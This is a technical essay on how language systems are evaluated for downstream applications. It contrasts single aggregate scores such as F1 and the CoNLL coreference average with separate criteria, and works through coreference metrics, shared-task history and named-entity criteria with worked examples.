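# Several Interpretable Criteria or One Aggregate Score: Evaluating Language Systems for Downstream Use

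## Scores, criteria and averages

A language system is a computer program that takes in text or speech and produces something from it, such as a translation, an answer, a summary or a list of the people in a news story. Often no human reads the output, and it goes straight into a downstream application, a product or process that uses it as input, such as a search engine or a database of facts compiled from newspaper archives. People who build these applications usually choose a language system by its published test scores, which tend to give one number per system. Researchers in several parts of the field have argued that several numbers would be more useful to these builders, each measuring a property they can recognise and care about.

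### Scoring the output or measuring the application

*Evaluating NLG systems* (van Miltenburg, 2023) distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which assesses a system's output in isolation, from extrinsic evaluation, which assesses its effect on downstream processes. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) illustrates the difference with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. An intrinsic test checks the accuracy of the parser's analyses, while an extrinsic test puts the parser inside a larger program, such as one that extracts answers from documents, and checks how the parser affects the answers.

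Language models can perform much better alone than people do when using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three models and to 1,298 people in the UK, most of whom had one of those models to consult. Given the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Model scores on exam-style questions about matching topics did not predict users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, but much of the loss occurred because users left out symptoms or passed over a correct suggestion, and a model with a higher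 exam score would not obviously fix that.

Machine translation shows a similar gap when programs, rather than people, use the translations. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) fed machine-translated sentences to programs for three tasks, including question answering, and compared each sentence's translation score with whether the program succeeded on it. The correlation was negligible for every metric tested.

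Researchers don't always measure the application, mostly because doing so is expensive. The textual entailment survey calls proper extrinsic evaluation often infeasible in an academic lab. *SPHERE* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate systems that people work with, found extrinsic evaluation in 10 of 18 language-processing papers, compared with 20 of 21 from human-computer interaction. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, still sees very little measurement of real-world impact in the language-processing literature. More money would not entirely solve this, because one parser or translation system may be used in many applications, including some that nobody has thought of when it is tested.

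Builders will therefore continue to rely on direct scores, and the remaining question is what form those scores should take. Splitting one direct score into several may let a builder who already knows what the application needs find the relevant score, though the separate scores still do not measure how well the system performs in the application.

### Precision, recall and F1

The standard direct scores come from document search. Count the items a system output correctly (true positives, TP), those it output wrongly (false positives, FP) and those it should have output but missed (false negatives, FN). Then

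$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, P, is the share of the system's output that is correct. Recall, R, is the share of all the correct items that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smaller of the two than the arithmetic mean is.

Suppose an article names ten people, and a system lists eight names, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. A system that lists only one name, correctly, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, which reflects the low recall better than the ordinary mean of 0.55 does.

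Precision and recall address different concerns. In the medical study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, which is a measure of precision. Yet at least one relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, depending on the model, often alongside incorrect ones.

How much each worry should count depends on the user. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on document search, points out that there is no absolute sense in which one pair of precision and recall values beats another. The chapter's answer is a family of measures with an explicit setting, β, for a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision:

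$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

(The chapter uses E, which is one minus this quantity.) F1 is the case β = 1. The same output from the system that listed eight names scores 0.63 at β = 2, 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 0.5. Using F1 therefore assumes that the system's users care equally about precision and recall.

### Averaging over items and over classes

Most tests contain items of several classes, such as news stories on different topics, and two kinds of averaging can give a single score for the whole test. Macro-averaging computes a score for each class and takes the mean, so every class counts equally. Micro-averaging pools all the items and computes one score, giving each item equal weight, so larger classes affect the result more.

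*Evaluation of text classification* (2008), a textbook section, gives an example in which a classifier assigns 20 documents to one topic, 10 of them correctly, and 100 to another, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 0.5 on the small topic and 0.9 on the large one. The macro-average is 0.7. The micro-average is 100/120, or about 0.83, which is close to the large topic's score because most of the assignments were to that topic.

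The gap also appears in real comparisons. On a well-known collection of Reuters news stories, the same textbook reports a micro-averaged F1 of 80% for naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and 89% for the support vector machine, which takes more computation. Macro-averaged over the 90 topics, the figures fall to 47% and 60%, because both methods do far worse on rare topics, naive Bayes especially. Its simplicity seems worth the lower score for sorting stories into the common topics, but probably not for finding the rare ones.

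Macro-averaging gives each class equal weight, but a very good result on one class can still offset a poor result on another. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) re-examines a 2017 contest in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked them by macro-averaged recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes. The system in fifth place had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and also the highest accuracy (the share of all tweets labelled correctly). The fifth-placed system looks like the better choice for an application where nobody knows in advance which sentiment will dominate.

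Contest organisers rarely explain their choice of average. Opitz examined 42 contest reports and found that 23.8% gave a formula for their metric, 10.9% gave a sensible argument for it, and 73.8% gave no argument or just appealed to custom. Two different formulas are both called "macro F1", and their scores for the same output can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Compensation and gates

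From here on, a criterion is a property of a system's output that has its own scoring rule and is reported separately. Examples are recall on pronouns and "the answer advises calling an ambulance". An aggregate score is one number computed from several criteria, tasks or metrics. A weight is the multiplier that sets how much each one contributes to that number.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, uses a simple aggregate score. Each criterion gets a yes or a no, and a model's score on a conversation is the weight of the criteria it satisfied divided by the total weight. An overall score of 0.884 means that the model satisfied 88.4% of the criteria by weight, but it doesn't show whether the missing 11.6% came from a slightly cold tone or a failure to mention emergency help.

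Totals of this kind let a good result on one criterion compensate for a bad result on another. The idea comes from the theory of decisions with several objectives. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that this theory distinguishes compensatory rules from those under which a poor result on any critical dimension limits the overall result. Whether compensation is acceptable depends on the use. A reader may well forgive clumsy style in an accurate translation, but in Reiter's example, a medical system that produces good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1% is unacceptable despite its superb average.

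Compensation also assumes a sensible rate for trading a gain on one criterion against a loss on another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. Scoring a legal test and a quantitative test from 0 to 1 does not make a gain of 0.05 an equal improvement on both.

A gate is a condition that a system must meet before other criteria can earn it any credit, so high scores elsewhere cannot compensate for failing it. There are also softer rules. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of combining four signals when three are at 0.9 and one fails. If the failing signal drops to 0.1, the ordinary mean is still 0.70, the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 0.52, and the minimum is 0.10. The minimum behaves most like a gate and has the same drawback, which is that one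 badly calibrated signal can decide the whole result.

Two invented systems show how much the rule for combining scores matters. Both do coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Separate criteria have been proposed most explicitly for this task. System A resolves 0.9 of the names and 0.5 of the pronouns correctly, while System B resolves 0.7 of each.

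| Rule | System A | System B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Mean of the two criteria | 0.70 | 0.70 | tie |
| Mean over 700 names and 300 pronouns | 0.78 | 0.70 | A |
| Mean over 300 names and 700 pronouns | 0.62 | 0.70 | B |
| Harmonic mean of the two criteria | 0.64 | 0.70 | B |
| Gate: at least 0.6 on pronouns, then names | fails | 0.70 | B |

The two systems have the same plain mean, but the choice between them matters to both kinds of user. An application that needs at least 0.6 on pronouns can use only B, and one that needs only names should take A. No rule in the table suits both. The harmonic mean ranks B higher, which is the wrong choice for the names-only user. Either user could have chosen correctly from the separate scores for names and pronouns.

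### What to ask of a score

Three questions apply to any scoring scheme, whether it yields one number or twenty.

Precision is easy for a user to interpret, since a score of 0.75 means that three of every four items in the output are right. The translation study found the scores of neural metrics, which are produced by trained models, hard to interpret, largely because their ranges are undefined. Even when a total score has a clear formula, a builder may not be able to tell from it which errors to expect.

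A serious argument for a single score is that it makes systems easy to compare. The psychologist John Swets, whose 1967 report on search systems van Rijsbergen quotes, wanted a single number because people could easily pass it on and understand it immediately, and because it would put all systems in a complete order. Separate criteria don't guarantee such an order. They can rank two systems if one is better on every criterion, but A and B above cannot be ranked until someone says what they will be used for. Opitz is untroubled by this and suggests that contests consider naming several winners. A buyer who has to choose among forty systems in an afternoon may still prefer a single ranking.

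Developers try to raise the number that others judge them by, so it is a problem if they can do so without improving the system. The textbook's example is a classifier for a topic that makes up 1% of documents. A program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless, and its recall of zero shows the failure. But a separate criterion can also be gamed, since a program that always answers "yes" has perfect recall.

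People who object to single scores may want any of three things, and people often confuse arguments about one with arguments about another. The most radical proposal is to publish the criteria with no official total. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky come close to this in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020). They argue that no ranking can satisfy every user, and they want public rankings of models to report figures such as size and speed, so that users can calculate totals with their own weights or filter out models that don't meet their requirements.

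A milder proposal is to keep the official total and report the score for each criterion beside it. DistressBench does this, with a subscore for each dimension computed in the same way as the total. Comparison stays easy, but people may continue to read only the total.

Another option is to keep a single number but combine the criteria by a better rule, such as a gate or a geometric mean. This is the only one of these proposals that changes the total itself, and it doesn't help a user whose needs differ from the ones built into the rule. Some evidence suggests that the gains can be small. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a set of grading criteria and the verdicts on them fixed, varied only the weighting and grouping, and found no consistent improvement. I would not expect that to hold for systems as lopsided as A, where the choice in the table changes with the rule, but it does suggest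 examining the criteria closely before adjusting the arithmetic.

Scores on separate criteria depend on having enough test items for each criterion. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided mathematical skill into 35 abilities and estimated each one for 41 models. The results were unstable for abilities with fewer than ten test questions. A finer breakdown therefore needs a bigger test, or some of its figures will be mostly noise.

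## The standard average for coreference and why it was adopted

Since 2011, researchers have ranked coreference systems mainly by the CoNLL score, the mean of three F1 scores. It became standard through a contest whose organisers needed to pick a winner although their colleagues did not agree on how to do so.

### Mentions and chains

In the text "Ada Obi runs the museum. The curator took it over in 2019, and she plans to retire next year," three expressions refer to the same woman: a name ("Ada Obi"), a nominal, or description ("the curator"), and a pronoun ("she"). Each expression is a mention, and together they form a chain. "The museum" and "it" form another chain. A program that collects facts about Ada Obi will miss her planned retirement unless a coreference system links "she" to her name.

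Human annotators mark the chains in a collection of texts, and their annotation serves as the gold standard. What they mark depends partly on convention. OntoNotes, the collection used in the contest, treats some verbs as mentions. In an example from *CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Ramshaw and colleagues, 2011), "grew", in a sentence about car sales, belongs to the same chain as "the strong growth" in the next sentence. OntoNotes also leaves out singletons, things that a text mentions only once. Genuine ambiguity in the text caused 25% of the disagreements between annotators, and annotator error caused 26%.

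In document search, each item can be marked right or wrong on its own. A coreference system instead produces a grouping, which can split a chain, merge two chains or leave out a mention. It isn't obvious how many errors each of these mistakes should count as, and every metric counts them differently.

### What each metric counts

Agarwal, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Named Entity Coreference*, list the recall formulas side by side. In the formulas below, $k$ is a gold chain, $r$ is an output chain, $|k|$ is the number of mentions in $k$, and $k \cap r$ is the set of mentions they share. Precision uses the same formulas with gold and output swapped.

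MUC, the oldest metric (1995), counts links. A chain of four mentions needs three links to hold it together, and recall is the share of these links that survive in the output:

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{MUC}} = \frac{\sum_k \left(|k| - |p(k)|\right)}{\sum_k \left(|k| - 1\right)}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the set of pieces the output breaks the gold chain into. Each mention missing from the output counts as its own piece.

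B-cubed (1998) counts mentions. Each gold mention earns the share of its gold chain that appears in the same output chain as the mention itself, and recall is the mean of these shares:

$$\text{Recall}_{B^3} = \frac{\sum_k \sum_r |k \cap r|^2 / |k|}{\sum_k |k|}$$

The square comes from the fact that each of the $|k \cap r|$ shared mentions earns $|k \cap r|/|k|$.

CEAF (2005) pairs each gold chain with at most one output chain, using whichever pairing gives the highest total similarity. With $g(k)$ as the partner of $k$ and $\varphi$ as the similarity of two chains,

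$$\text{Recall}_{\text{CEAF}} = \frac{\sum_k \varphi(k, g(k))}{\sum_k \varphi(k, k)}$$

A gold chain without a partner adds nothing to the numerator. CEAFm, the per-mention version, defines similarity as $|k \cap r|$. CEAFe, the per-entity version, defines it as $2|k \cap r| / (|k| + |r|)$, the F1 of one chain measured against the other. CEAFe gives a chain of two mentions the same weight as a chain of fifty, much as macro-averaging gives small and large classes equal weight.

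LEA is the newest of these metrics. Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, proposed it as a replacement for the others. It counts every pair of mentions in a chain, so a chain of $n$ mentions has $n(n-1)/2$ links, and it weights each chain by its size:

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{LEA}} = \frac{\sum_k |k| \sum_r \text{link}(k \cap r) / \text{link}(k)}{\sum_k |k|}$$

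### Two outputs with the same score

Agarwal and colleagues apply the metrics to a small invented example with two gold chains, {John Doe, he1, he2, he3} and {Richard Roe, he4, he5}. Output 1 is {John Doe, he1, he2} and {Richard Roe, he4}, which keeps both names and loses one pronoun from each chain. Output 2 is {he1, he2, he3} and {he4, he5}, which keeps every pronoun and loses both names. The figures below apply to both outputs.

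| Metric | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | (2 + 1)/5 = 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B-cubed | (9/4 + 4/3)/7 = 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CEAFm | (3 + 2)/7 = 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CEAFe | (6/7 + 4/5)/2 = 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LEA | (4 × 3/6 + 3 × 1/3)/7 = 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The CoNLL score is the mean of the MUC, B-cubed and CEAFe F1 scores, and it is 0.75 for each output. The paper gives the MUC F1 as 0.74, which is 0.01 too low, as are a few of its other figures.

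Someone building a database of facts about people can use output 1 but not output 2, which shows that somebody did several things but doesn't identify the person. The outputs tie because all five formulas use only the sizes of chains and of their overlaps, and so treat a name and a pronoun as interchangeable. Averaging equal scores can't separate the outputs. Changing LEA's weights, which Moosavi and Strube allow users to do for chains that matter more to them, can't either, because both outputs recover the same share of links in each gold chain and contain no wrong links. Agarwal and colleagues' metric, which accepts a chain only if it contains the name, gives output 1 a score of 0.83 and output 2 a score of 0.

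The same thing happens with real systems. Ilić Holen (2013), in *Critical Reflections on Evaluation Practices in Coreference Resolution*, checked the output of a well-known system on five short texts. One gold chain contained a woman's name, Chang Mei-liang, her position as chairperson of a women's organisation, and four pronouns referring to her. The system returned only three of the pronouns. Ilić Holen points out that, from these alone, the referent could have been a ship or a pet. The five metrics in the comparison still gave this chain F1 scores between 46% and 75%.

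### How a contest came to average three metrics

The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) runs shared tasks, contests in which teams test their systems on the same data. The 2011 task was coreference in English, and the 2012 task was coreference in English, Chinese and Arabic.

Before that, results were hard to compare. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes about two decades of work in which researchers devised their own evaluations on two main collections with different annotation rules. Some gave their systems the correct mentions and tested only the grouping, while others made the systems find the mentions too. One system in the 2011 contest scored 55.96 when it had to find the mentions and 73.83 when the organisers supplied them.

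The organisers needed a single number for each system to name a winner. They asked other researchers which metric to use, hoping for a consensus, but were told that each had pros and cons. They therefore adopted a 2009 proposal to average MUC, B-cubed and CEAF, reasoning that links, mentions and entities are three different and important dimensions of the task. They acknowledged that a weighted average might be best for a particular use, but wrote that "we don't have an end task in mind" and weighted the three equally. Elsewhere in their report, they call the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

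Equal weights were a reasonable default for the organisers of a general contest, who could not know what each system would be used for. The resulting ranking becomes a problem when a builder with a specific end task relies on it to choose a system.

The choice of average affected the result. A rule-based system from Stanford won the main 2011 ranking with a score of 57.79, against 55.99 for the runner-up. The Stanford system did not have the best MUC or B-cubed score, and won because its CEAFe score was 3.5 points higher than any other system's. The system with the best MUC score finished sixth.

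MUC alone would have been a poor measure, however, because it penalizes merging chains very little. Moosavi and Strube calculated that a system linking all the gold mentions of the 2012 English test set into a single chain would have a MUC F1 of 87.91, while the best real system of the time had 72.60.

Averaging can offset a fault of this kind if the other metrics don't share it. In one of Moosavi and Strube's examples, a gold chain has eight mentions. One output finds all eight but splits them into two chains of four, and another finds only one of these halves. The first output scores 0.44 on CEAFe and the second 0.67, because CEAFe can pair the gold chain with only one half and treats the other half as an error. MUC and B-cubed both score the first output higher, and averaging the three metrics gives the sensible order, with 0.68 for the first output and 0.56 for the second.

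### One scorer for everyone

The contests also gave researchers a shared scoring program, though getting it right took three years. During the 2011 contest the organisers discovered that their program could count a correct mention twice if a system listed it twice. One team had tuned its system with the faulty program, and after the correction its score fell by about 8 points and it dropped from second place to ninth.

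A deeper problem was that the original papers on B-cubed and CEAF gave examples only for systems that find exactly the gold mentions, which real systems seldom do. Researchers extended the metrics to other cases in different ways. Suppose the gold chain is {a, b, c} and the output is {a, b, d}. B-cubed precision is 1.00 under one published variant, 0.556 under another and 0.444 under the original formula. The first variant is plainly unsatisfactory because it gives full precision to an output with a wrong mention, but a reader of two papers that both reported "B-cubed" could not tell from the scores that they had used different variants. The contests had adopted yet another variant, and their program also implemented it incorrectly.

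In 2014, Pradhan and colleagues returned to the original formulas, published a tested scoring program and rescored every entry from both years. CoNLL's *Reference Implementation of Coreference Scoring Algorithms*, the program's web page, mentions an email exchange with one of the inventors of B-cubed during this work. The 2011 winner's B-cubed score fell from 68.3 to 48.9 and its CoNLL score from 57.8 to 51.5. The first two places stayed the same and the third and fourth swapped, but the official rankings were not changed. Later researchers could compare their results with the new scores.

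This benefit comes more from the shared program and data than from the average. The same program also prints scores for MUC, B-cubed, both forms of CEAF, and BLANC, all of which became comparable across papers at the same time.

### How far the metrics agree

How the three metrics are combined matters because they rank systems differently. Ilić Holen measured their agreement using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on as many pairs of systems as they disagree on. For the 2011 contest, the correlation between MUC and CEAFe was 0.22. Ignoring ties, the two metrics therefore put about 39% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. B-cubed correlated at 0.46 with MUC and 0.47 with CEAFe. In 2012 the correlations among the metrics were higher, from 0.46 to 0.70.

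These figures predate the corrected program, and part of the disagreement seems to have come from errors in the earlier version. For the 18 systems in the main 2011 ranking, the correlation between MUC and CEAFe is 0.29 with the scores published at the time and 0.52 with the corrected ones. Even at 0.52, the two metrics order roughly one pair of systems in four differently. The objection therefore still holds, but it is weaker than the 0.22 quoted from this period suggests.

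### The mention identification effect

Moosavi and Strube mainly object to an error that two of the three metrics share. In the earlier Doe and Roe example, a system might output only the single chain {John Doe, Richard Roe}. Its only connection is wrong, so it should score zero, as it does under MUC and LEA. But B-cubed gives it an F1 of 0.14 and CEAFe gives it 0.27, so its CoNLL score is also 0.14. B-cubed and CEAFe give credit because each name overlaps with its gold chain by one mention, the name itself. A system therefore earns credit for finding a mention, whatever it connects the mention to, which Moosavi and Strube call the mention identification effect.

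To see how much this matters on real data, they took the output of the best system of the time on the 2012 English test set, which has 19,764 mentions in 4,532 chains. They first removed 1,075 mentions that had only wrong links. Then they returned to the original output and made it worse by adding gold mentions that the system had missed, joined into new chains in which every link was wrong. One version had many small chains, and the other had fewer, larger ones. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column is the mean of the other three.

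| Output | MUC | B-cubed | CEAFe | CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.60 | 60.52 | 57.05 | 63.39 |
| 1,075 wrongly linked mentions removed | 75.24 | 60.67 | 53.27 | 63.06 |
| 1,350 wrong chains of two mentions added | 69.38 | 62.21 | 58.35 | 63.31 |
| 283 larger wrong chains added | 71.90 | 64.60 | 56.51 | 64.34 |

Cleaning up the output lowered the CoNLL score by 0.33, while adding 283 entirely wrong chains raised it by 0.95. For comparison, second and third place in the 2011 contest were 0.03 apart. Only MUC correctly ranked each of the three altered outputs above or below the original.

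Moosavi and Strube conclude that nobody can expect a reliable score from averaging three unreliable ones. The example of the split chain shows that this is too strong as a general rule, because averaging reduces errors that point in different directions. But B-cubed and CEAFe make up two thirds of the average and their errors have a common cause, so those errors carry over into the average.

They also complain that the average hides the difference between precision and recall. A question-answering program may need high precision from a coreference system but tolerate missing links, and a mean of three F1 scores does not help its builder. Looking at the components would not fully solve this, because in the experiment with the larger wrong chains, CEAFe recall rose from 54.88 to 69.50 although the system had not found one additional correct link.

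### Gains that did not reach applications

By a year later, the best system was about 10 points ahead of the 2011 winner on the CoNLL score. In *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, the same researchers wrote that this improvement "does not seem to be visible in downstream tasks" (Moosavi and Strube, 2017). They offered no measurements from applications to support this, so it is little more than an informed impression.

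Their measurements suggest a cause other than the metric. On the CoNLL test set, the rule-based system scored 55.60 and the best neural system 65.39. On WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles annotated under the same guidelines, the scores were 51.77 and 52.65, so a lead of almost 10 points shrank to less than one. Depending on the genre, between 37% and 76% of the names and nominals in the CoNLL test chains also occur in chains in the training texts, and the neural system had learned many of its connections from particular words. Its lead under LEA shrank in the same way, from 12 points to less than 2. A better metric on the same test set would therefore have shown the same illusory progress, and so would a set of separate criteria. Testing on new texts addresses this separate problem, and builders probably need it at least as much as they need better metrics or separate criteria.

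### Keeping one score and adding others

Despite all this criticism, the yearly shared task on multilingual coreference still ranks systems by the CoNLL score, and the latest edition is a good defence of the practice. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten systems tested on 27 datasets in 19 languages. The official number is the CoNLL score averaged over the datasets with equal weight. The paper also reports the components of the CoNLL score, as well as LEA, BLANC, two scores for finding mentions, and versions with stricter and looser rules on what counts as finding a mention.

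Without one main number, a reader would face hundreds of figures for many languages and datasets, with no obvious place to start. It also lets the organisers follow progress. The data change every year, so raw scores from different years aren't comparable. The organisers therefore retrain the same baseline system each year and measure the winner against it. In 2026 the best system beat the baseline by more than 41%. The best system built on a large language model beat it by 36%, up from 12% a year earlier.

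Apart from minor differences, the other coreference metrics ranked the ten systems in the same order as the official score. The choice of which metrics to average is therefore much less of a concern, at least for systems as far apart as these. The agreement does not resolve the problem in the Doe and Roe example, because if none of the metrics account for names, their rankings can match perfectly and still mislead someone who needs names.

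Changing the rule for matching mentions made more difference than any change of metric. The official score counts a mention as found if the system identifies its head, the main word of the phrase, so "driver" is enough for "the driver of the train". Three of the ten systems output only heads, and they lost about 30 points when the organisers required the whole phrase. The winner among the systems based on language models fell from 74.32 to 41.83, while the third-placed one fell only from 68.69 to 65.30 and would have won. An application that shows users the whole phrase needs the stricter score, and a builder who chose a system for it from the official ranking alone would have picked a worse one.

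Scores for individual datasets also helped reveal an error. The baseline scored just 6.8 on the new Latin texts, and the organisers later traced low results there to a mistake in converting the annotation. In a preliminary test after the repair, the baseline scored 37. The mistake had lowered its average across all 27 datasets by about a point, which nobody would have noticed from the average alone.

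Some properties that people care about are hard to turn into a score. The 2026 contest focused on entities that recur across long stretches of text, such as characters in novels, and the organisers tried to design a metric for these alone. They gave up because they thought it unfair to give a system no credit for a chain slightly shorter than the cut-off. Instead, they plotted the ordinary score for documents with longer and longer chains. Two systems based on language models were only half a point apart overall, but on the documents with the longest chains, one held steady and the other lost roughly 15 points.

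The organisers also report results by the part of speech of each mention's head, which separates proper names from pronouns. Of their supplementary figures, these come closest to what a builder would need to tell the two Doe and Roe outputs apart.

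## Named people, organisations and places: entity-level F1 and scores by mention type

Agarwal and colleagues designed their criteria for applications that look for particular people, organisations and places, such as programs that fill a database or collect sentences for a short biography. An earlier version, *Named Person Coreference in English News* (Agarwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018), concentrated on people and compared just two systems on organisations and places. It argued that a single number covering every aspect of a system is hard to interpret, and proposed several criteria based on the errors that real systems make. The 2019 paper extended the full comparison to organisations and places.

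### Why a chain needs a name

These applications store each fact under a name, so a fact is useful only if the program can identify whom it concerns. But much of the information about a person is in sentences that don't repeat the name. *Supplementary material for Evaluation of Named Entity Coreference* (2019) reports that 55% of the mentions of named people in the news and magazine texts of OntoNotes are pronouns or nominals. The figure is 44% for organisations and 32% for places. A program that only recognises names will miss these mentions, so coreference resolution has to link them to the names.

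Linking mentions helps fill a database only if the system ties them to the right name. A system may correctly link "she" to "the student" and to another "she", but if the chain contains no name, it adds nothing to the database. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation for such uses should check for the name first, which the standard metrics don't do.

The claim that a chain without a name is useless is the weakest step in the argument, though it is nearly true for a database of named people. "The German chancellor" identifies one person on any given date, and a translation program choosing between "he" and "she" can get the gender from a chain without a name.

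In the OntoNotes training texts, 87% of masculine pronouns (he, him, his) belong to a named person's coreference chain, but only 80% of feminine ones do. Criteria restricted to named people therefore leave out a larger share of what the texts report about women than about men. Neither version of the paper includes an application run on the systems' output, so the case for the criteria rests on argument rather than measured gains.

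### How to compute the criteria

The main criterion is NEC F1, where NEC stands for named entity coreference. It takes four steps:

1. For each gold chain, list every form of the name that occurs in it. One OntoNotes article calls the same newsletter writer Frank Curzio, Francis X. Curzio and Mr. Curzio.
2. Find the candidates, which are the output chains that contain at least one of these forms.
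3. Compute the F1 of each candidate against the gold chain and keep the highest. If there is no candidate, the gold chain scores zero.
4. Take the mean over all the gold chains.

With $K$ as the set of gold chains that contain a name, and $R_k$ as the candidates for gold chain $k$,

$$\text{NEC F1} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \; \max_{r \in R_k} \frac{2|k \cap r|}{|k| + |r|}$$

The fraction is the same similarity measure that CEAFe uses. The name condition is new, and under it a chain without the name gets no credit for its correct pronouns.

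In the Doe and Roe example, output 1 scores 6/7 for Doe and 4/5 for Roe, with a mean of 0.83. Output 2 contains neither name, so it has no candidates and scores 0. The standard score is 0.75 for both.

A larger example from Agarwal and colleagues in 2018 has three men, one with five pronouns and two with two pronouns each. The first output contains only the first man's chain, which is complete. The second groups all nine pronouns correctly but includes no names. The third finds all three names, each with one or two of its pronouns. Agarwal and colleagues consider the third output the best and the second nearly worthless. The standard score ranks the second highest, at 0.79, and ties the others at 0.63. NEC F1, calculated from its definition, is 0.33, 0 and 0.76 respectively, which matches their ranking. However, NEC F1 gives every named entity equal weight, and someone interested only in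 the first man would prefer the first output.

Three further criteria accompany NEC F1. The share of entities not found is the percentage of gold chains that match no named chain from the system. NEC F1 by mention type is calculated with only the names, only the pronouns or only the nominals kept in each chain. The last criterion covers the errors of splitting one entity into several named chains and merging several named entities into one chain.

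### What the criteria showed about five systems

Agarwal and colleagues tested five systems on the newswire, broadcast news and magazine texts of OntoNotes. Three came from Stanford. One was rule-based, and a version of it had won the 2011 contest; the others were its statistical and neural successors. Kenton Lee and colleagues published the remaining two, both neural, in 2017 and 2018. All five are now outdated, but they differ enough to show what the criteria add.

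| System | Not found: people, organisations, places | NEC F1: people, organisations, places | Standard score: people, organisations, places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (2010) | 16%, 34%, 14% | 0.55, 0.42, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.41, 0.56 |
| Statistical (2015) | 36%, 40%, 21% | 0.46, 0.39, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.46, 0.61 |
| Neural (2016) | 21%, 29%, 17% | 0.61, 0.50, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.52, 0.65 |
| Lee (2017) | 28%, 26%, 12% | 0.58, 0.58, 0.76 | 0.69, 0.56, 0.68 |
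| Lee (2018) | 7.5%, 15%, 8% | 0.80, 0.69, 0.81 | 0.77, 0.61, 0.69 |

The first two rows are the paper's best evidence. The standard score for people rose from 0.50 to 0.56 with the statistical system, but NEC F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.46 and the share of people not found rose from 16% to 36%. Organisations and places show the same reversal.

NEC F1 counts a chain that the system fails to find as zero, so dividing it by the share of chains found gives roughly the average quality of the rest. For people, this is 0.65 for the rule-based system and 0.72 for the statistical one. The statistical system found far fewer people but produced better chains for those it found. A builder who wants an entry for as many people as possible should have kept the rule-based system, while one who cares more about the quality of each entry had a reason to switch. For people, the five systems rank in the same order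 on this adjusted figure as on the standard score.

The standard metrics are sensitive to whether a system finds an entity, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far in saying that they are not. If a system returns Doe's chain perfectly but omits Roe, its standard score drops from 1 to 0.71. NEC F1 gives the omission more weight, dropping from 1 to 0.50.

The experiment is also a weaker test of the name condition than the Doe and Roe example suggests. Before scoring, the authors deleted every output chain that had no name as the head of any of its mentions. They appear to have done this for the standard score too, since they report it separately for people, organisations and places. In the example, this deletion would remove all of output 2, so its standard score would also be zero. Anyone could therefore get much of the benefit of the name condition by filtering the output and running the standard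 scoring program.

The standard score and NEC F1 agree more often than a reader might expect from the argument. They order the systems differently in four of 30 comparisons (ten pairs from five systems, for each of three entity types), and three of those four are between the rule-based and statistical systems. The 2018 system scores highest on both measures for all three types. It also misses the fewest entities of each type, so a builder who wanted the best available system would have chosen correctly from the standard score.

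A year earlier, without that system in the comparison, the top system for people depended on which score was used. Lee's 2017 system led the Stanford neural system by 0.71 to 0.68 on the standard score but trailed it by 0.563 to 0.572 on the new F1. The test had 320 chains, so the 0.009 gap in F1 is equivalent to about three perfect chains, and it would be safer to call that result a tie.

Organisations were the hardest of the three types for the 2018 system, and they still seem to be. *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli, 2026) reports F1 for the links within chains on OntoNotes, with the correct mentions supplied. The scores are 0.90 for people, 0.85 for places and 0.77 for organisations.

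### Names, pronouns and nominals

The scores by mention type show where even the best of the five systems was weak.

| Lee (2018), NEC F1 | Names | Pronouns | Nominals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Organisations | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Places | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

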